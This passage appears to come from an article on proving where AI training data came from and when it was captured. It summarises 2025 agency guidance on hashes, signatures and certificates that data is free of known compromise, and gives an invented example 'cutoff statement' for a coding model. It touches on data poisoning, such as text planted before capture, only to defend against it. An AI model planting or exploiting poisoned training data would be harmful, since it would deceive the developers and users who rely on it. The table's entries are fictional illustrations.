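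Security agencies ask for more, although their advice is voluntary. In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published guidance recommending hashes, digital signatures and a signed record of the data's origins that people can add to but not alter. The guidance also advises companies that use another developer's model to seek assurances about its training data, including a certificate that the data contained no known compromised data. This certificate is a weak assurance because it covers only "known" problems, so a developer who never looked for compromised data could sign it honestly. A company should also ask what the developer checked and how.

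### A one-page cutoff statement

Developers could answer most of these questions on one page. The example below, with invented entries, is for the model behind a coding assistant.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model | Example Coder 1.0, finished on 30 November 2026 |
| Trusted cutoff | 31 December 2022, by capture date, for all web pages and public code |
| Exceptions | Manuals and release notes for 300 libraries, from signed releases up to 30 April 2026 (0.2% of training tokens) |
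| Waiting period | Six months for the exceptions |
| Download dates | January to May 2026 |
| Evidence that the web files are unchanged | All hashes match a list that a university library made in February 2023 |
| List of training files | Root published and timestamped on 2 November 2026, the day before training began |
| Removed documents | 1,204, each logged with a reason |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff and two contractors wrote it in 2026, with help from a 2026 model; the trusted cutoff does not cover it |
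| Knowledge cutoff for users | December 2022 in general; April 2026 for the listed libraries |
| Measured effective cutoffs | Wikipedia: early 2021. News: September 2022. Both tests ran without search or added instructions |
| Information added during use | Today's date and the documentation for the project's library versions |
| Outside audit | An auditor checked every web file against the 2023 list and repeated 10 of 1,000 training intervals |
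| What remains unproven | That nobody planted text before its capture, and that no unlisted data entered the other 990 intervals |
| Next statement | Due with any change to the weights |
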